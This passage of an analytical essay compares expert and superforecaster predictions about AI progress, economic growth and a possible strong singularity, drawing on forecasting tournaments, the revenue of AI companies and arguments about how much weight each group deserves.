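The surveyed economists' growth forecasts depended little on how likely they thought rapid AI progress was, because most expected even rapid progress to have a modest effect. Similarly, a sceptic who gives a strong singularity a 2% chance once AI can do nearly all research can't reasonably put the overall chance above 2%, even after becoming certain that AI will reach that point. The forecasting record therefore most affects people already inclined to believe the economic part of the argument.

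Believers can reply that superforecasters tend to assume the world changes slowly, and that if this assumption misled them about AI's abilities, it may also mislead them about growth. This argument has some merit, but the same assumption helped them on climate technology, and forecasts of no change were more accurate than those of most individual participants in the tournament. World output has also grown far more steadily than AI benchmark scores, so assuming slow change is more reasonable for growth than for benchmarks.

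An earlier contest gives some direct evidence that forecasters can be too cautious about what AI will be able to do without being too cautious about everything connected with it. In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts about AI from the prediction website Metaculus, and it analysed them after 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Open Philanthropy, 2023) reports that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of relevant publications. They had also slightly overestimated economic indicators, though chance could explain that error.

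AI companies' revenue in 2025 is evidence for the other side, since it is an economic measure and grew much faster than forecast. But it is far from a test of explosive growth. The three companies' combined annualised revenue was about $30 billion, or around 0.03% of world output, and revenue can grow very quickly from such a small base without noticeably changing the growth of the world economy. If it kept multiplying at the same rate for several more years, the economists' forecasts would be very hard to defend.

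### Whether to reweight the groups

The tournament gives a modest reason to trust its experts more than its superforecasters on questions about AI's abilities. The usual way to compare two forecasters is to divide the probability one gave to what happened by the probability the other gave. On the four AI outcomes, the experts' probabilities were 2.2 to 3.7 times the superforecasters'. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, which would justify almost ignoring the superforecasters.

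But multiplying the ratios treats the four outcomes as separate surprises, when all four happened largely because language models improved unexpectedly fast. If they count as one surprise, the typical ratio is about 2.8, and someone who began by trusting the groups equally should now give experts about 74% of the weight. If they count as two, experts should get about 89%. The lower figure seems more reasonable, because the groups' forecasts for the same benchmarks in 2030 had barely differed, and because superforecasters on the newer panel have been at least as optimistic as experts about software tasks.

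This reweighting makes little difference to the question of a strong singularity. Weighting the two groups equally in METR's pilot puts the chance of a threefold speed-up in AI progress at 14%. Giving the experts 74% of the weight raises it to about 17%, and ignoring the superforecasters raises it to 20%. No weighting makes it likely that AI progress will triple in speed, let alone that technology as a whole will become ten times faster. Asking the same people again would probably change the forecast more, since they answered before AI began doing a sizeable share of AI research.

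There is no comparable reason to change how much weight each group gets on economic growth or catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute found that tournament participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted under the researchers' direction, concluded that the field still lacks the resolved forecasts it would need to calibrate its methods. It also noted that people with similar training who look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

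The tournament's next questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. Others cover the share of American output that comes from software and information services, and how many people in OECD countries are in the labour force. Those two will be among the first tests of the groups' economic forecasts.
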